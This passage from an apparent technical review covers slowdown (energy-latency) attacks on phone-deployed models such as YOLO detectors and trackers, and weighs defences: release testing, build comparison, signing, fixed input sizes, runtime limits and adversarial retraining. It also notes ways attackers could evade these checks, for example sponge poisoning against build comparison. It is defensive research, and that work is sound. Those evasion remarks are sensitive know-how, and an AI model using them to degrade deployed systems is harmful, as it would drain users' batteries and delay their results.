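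Gu and colleagues describe EVADE, a broader test of Overload and three similar attacks across 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. Attacks made for one version or size of YOLO did not work on others, but they did work when the same model was exported to a different file format. Overload also still worked after 8-bit quantisation. Converting a model for a phone therefore does not protect it by itself. If many apps use the same popular detector, one attack might work on all of them, though the delay would vary from phone to phone.

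### Testing the compiled model before release

Developers can look for a slowdown by running the compiled model on real phones. Nachin and colleagues note that developers can run ExecuTorch's exported graph in PyTorch before release. Such a test on a computer helps check the model's answers, but it can't measure how long the model will take on a phone's NPU.

Tummalapalli and colleagues' procedure is a reasonable model for such a test. They left each device at about 22°C for ten minutes, loaded the model, discarded one run and waited until the temperature was stable. They then recorded 20 runs individually. On the Galaxy, generating the text for 20 runs took over 20 minutes, so repeating the test for every model, phone and compiler version would take a long time. A developer should also test inputs of different sizes and types, and record the slowest runs, because an average can hide occasional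 long delays, from recompilation for example.

Energy use is harder to measure than running time. Ehsani and colleagues explain that an external power meter is accurate but usually requires opening the phone and bypassing its battery, which can change how the phone heats up. Estimates based on CPU clock speed become unreliable as the phone gets hot. Android apps can read the battery's voltage and current, but the tester has to control the screen and background activity and repeat the runs. iPhone apps can't read the power use of individual components, so Tummalapalli and colleagues could record only the battery level and a general heat category.

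A release test can catch a model that is slow on every run, but it will probably miss the triggered or phone-specific slowdowns discussed earlier. It can also miss a small slowdown, since ordinary heating changed the speed by 15 to 40 per cent in the tests above. No one appears to have tried a release test against an attacker who knew which phones and inputs the developer would use.

### Comparing and signing builds

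A developer can detect operators that have moved to the CPU by comparing a model's partitions and kernels with those of a known-good build. The comparison takes little effort once the developer has a trusted build for each phone and compiler version. But keeping these builds up to date takes work, because a legitimate update can also change the partitions. To avoid false alarms, the developer would need to run both models with the same software.

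This check compares only the model's structure. Sponge poisoning changes the weights and leaves every operator in place, so the two builds would look identical. An attacker who expected the comparison could choose such an attack. The check also can't detect a harmful input, because the input doesn't change the model. Apparently no one has published a test of build comparison as a defence against slowdown attacks.

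Signing protects the model after the developer has approved it. The developer computes a hash of the model file, a short value that changes if the file changes, and signs it with a private key. The app verifies the signature and the hash before loading the model. An attacker who intercepts a download or overwrites the model in shared storage can't produce a valid signature for the new file.

Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, a system that makes a related check by verifying the model's hash at start-up. It lengthened start-up by 50 to 69 per cent, or 449 milliseconds on average, and worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps. Most failures involved unsupported models or operators. A simple signature check might take less time, because MMGuard also changes the model so that it works only with the right app.

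The signature check runs inside the app, so an attacker who repackages the app can try to remove the check. Signing therefore helps people who have the genuine app more than those who install a copy from an unknown source. A valid signature also doesn't show that the model is safe. If a developer downloads a poisoned model, tests only its accuracy and signs it, the model will pass the check on every phone.

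MMGuard was not designed to prevent slowdowns. In their survey, Huang and colleagues sort mobile defences into model obfuscation, authorisation, execution in a protected part of the processor, and watermarking. Most of these are meant to prevent model theft or to prove ownership afterwards. Huang and colleagues name availability as a security goal, but their table of defences lists none against energy-latency attacks. Some of the defences also slow inference. One system that runs a language model in a protected environment increased the wait for the first token by 5.2 to 28.3 per cent.

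### Fixing the input's shape

Scaling or padding every input to one size prevents the recompilation described earlier. It also limits how much arithmetic an ordinary network does, since a larger image no longer requires more computation.

Padding adds computation for small inputs. The small classifier from earlier needs 180,160 multiplications for a 16-by-16 image. If the developer fixes the size at 32 by 32 and pads smaller images, every image needs 968,128, or 5.4 times as many. Scaling every image down to 16 by 16 would avoid the extra work but lose detail. A compromise is to prepare a few sizes in advance, but this works only if the runtime keeps all of them ready, and MNN did not.

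If the app enforces a fixed input size before the input reaches the model, an attacker can't bypass it by choosing another size. But the attacker can still change the image's content to remove zeros or avoid early exits. No published study seems to have tested fixed input sizes as a defence on phones.

### Limits on the work entering a stage

A run-time limit restricts how much work the model may do, whether or not an input looks suspicious. Gu and colleagues distinguish between limiting what enters a computationally intensive stage and limiting what leaves it.

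In object detection, the NMS filter is the computation-heavy stage. In the worst case, it compares every pair of candidate boxes, so n boxes need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. One attack in the survey, Groundswell, raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000, which raises the worst case from 5,050 comparisons to about 180 million. If the app passes only the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates to the filter, the maximum is 499,500 comparisons. If it instead keeps only the best 300 boxes after filtering, the filter may still make all 180 million.

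The actual slowdown is smaller because a GPU makes many comparisons at once and the rest of the detector takes as long as before. Groundswell increased the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, a factor of 2.7.

In the EVADE tests, lowering the maximum number of returned boxes from 300 to 10 reduced the output under attack from 152–300 boxes to 6–8, close to the normal number. But this limit applies after NMS, and the test counted only the boxes returned, so the result does not show that NMS did less work. A limit of 10 would also discard real objects in a crowded street.

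Limiting the output can still protect the next stage, though not always completely. SlowTrack works even when the detector returns a limited number of boxes, because the tracker keeps old objects while new ones arrive. A defence called TrackShield limits how many objects enter each matching step inside the tracker. Gu and colleagues report that this reduced tracking time under SlowTrack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin. Deleting suspicious tracks and restricting new ones lowered it to 6.3 milliseconds. The full defence took about a millisecond per frame, and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100 to 0.7 per cent.

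TrackShield's limit applied too late to prevent most of the work in a tracker that also compares what objects look like. That comparison took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking. The most aggressive settings also ruined tracking on normal video. The tests used existing attack images and did not include attacks redesigned around the defence. An attacker might stay just below the limit at every stage and still make the whole task late, so an app also needs a limit on the whole task.

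Limiting the length of a language model's output also limits the computation, as with the translation model described earlier, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to process a long prompt.

An app can also limit total running time or run the model less often when the phone gets hot. This protects the battery, but some results will be missing rather than late. Gu and colleagues describe a multi-model system in which defending against a slowdown attack meant either a collapse in throughput or discarding 96.7 per cent of the data. Developers should therefore decide in advance what a phone app does when it reaches a limit, such as returning a simpler answer or finishing the task later. Users with difficult inputs or hot phones would reach the limit even without an attack.

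### Training a detector to resist the attack

Wang and colleagues tried to stop the extra boxes from appearing in the first place. Their method, Underload, retrains a detector on attacked images and uses the speed of the hardware to decide how many boxes are acceptable. If C is the number of candidate boxes, the filter must satisfy

αC²/S + βC/B < T − T_network

Here S is the speed at which the device compares boxes, and B is the bandwidth between its CPU and GPU. T is the time allowed per frame (33.3 milliseconds at 30 frames a second), T_network is the time the neural network takes, and α and β are scaling factors. A slower device can handle fewer boxes, so its detector needs more protection.

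The method focuses training on the background of each image, where an attacker can create false objects with smaller changes. On a Jetson Orin NX, the retrained detector processed 43 frames a second under attack, compared with 13 before retraining. Real-time video needs 30.

Retraining lowered accuracy on normal images. For YOLOv5s, a standard accuracy score fell from 73.3 to 68.9 per cent on one set of everyday photographs and from 50.7 to 34.6 per cent on driving scenes. The drop on driving scenes would be hard to justify unless attacks were common. Retraining also takes far more computation than adding a limit before the filter, and it doesn't protect models that aren't object detectors.

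Wang and colleagues tested the defence against three published attacks, but not against one designed to defeat it. In their survey, Gu and colleagues mention only one case in which researchers adapted a latency attack to the defences. This was the test of twelve image-cleaning methods described earlier, and all twelve failed. The retrained detector might do better, since retraining changes the model rather than the image. But its 43 frames a second was measured on a development board under known attacks, and the rate could be lower on a phone or under a new attack.
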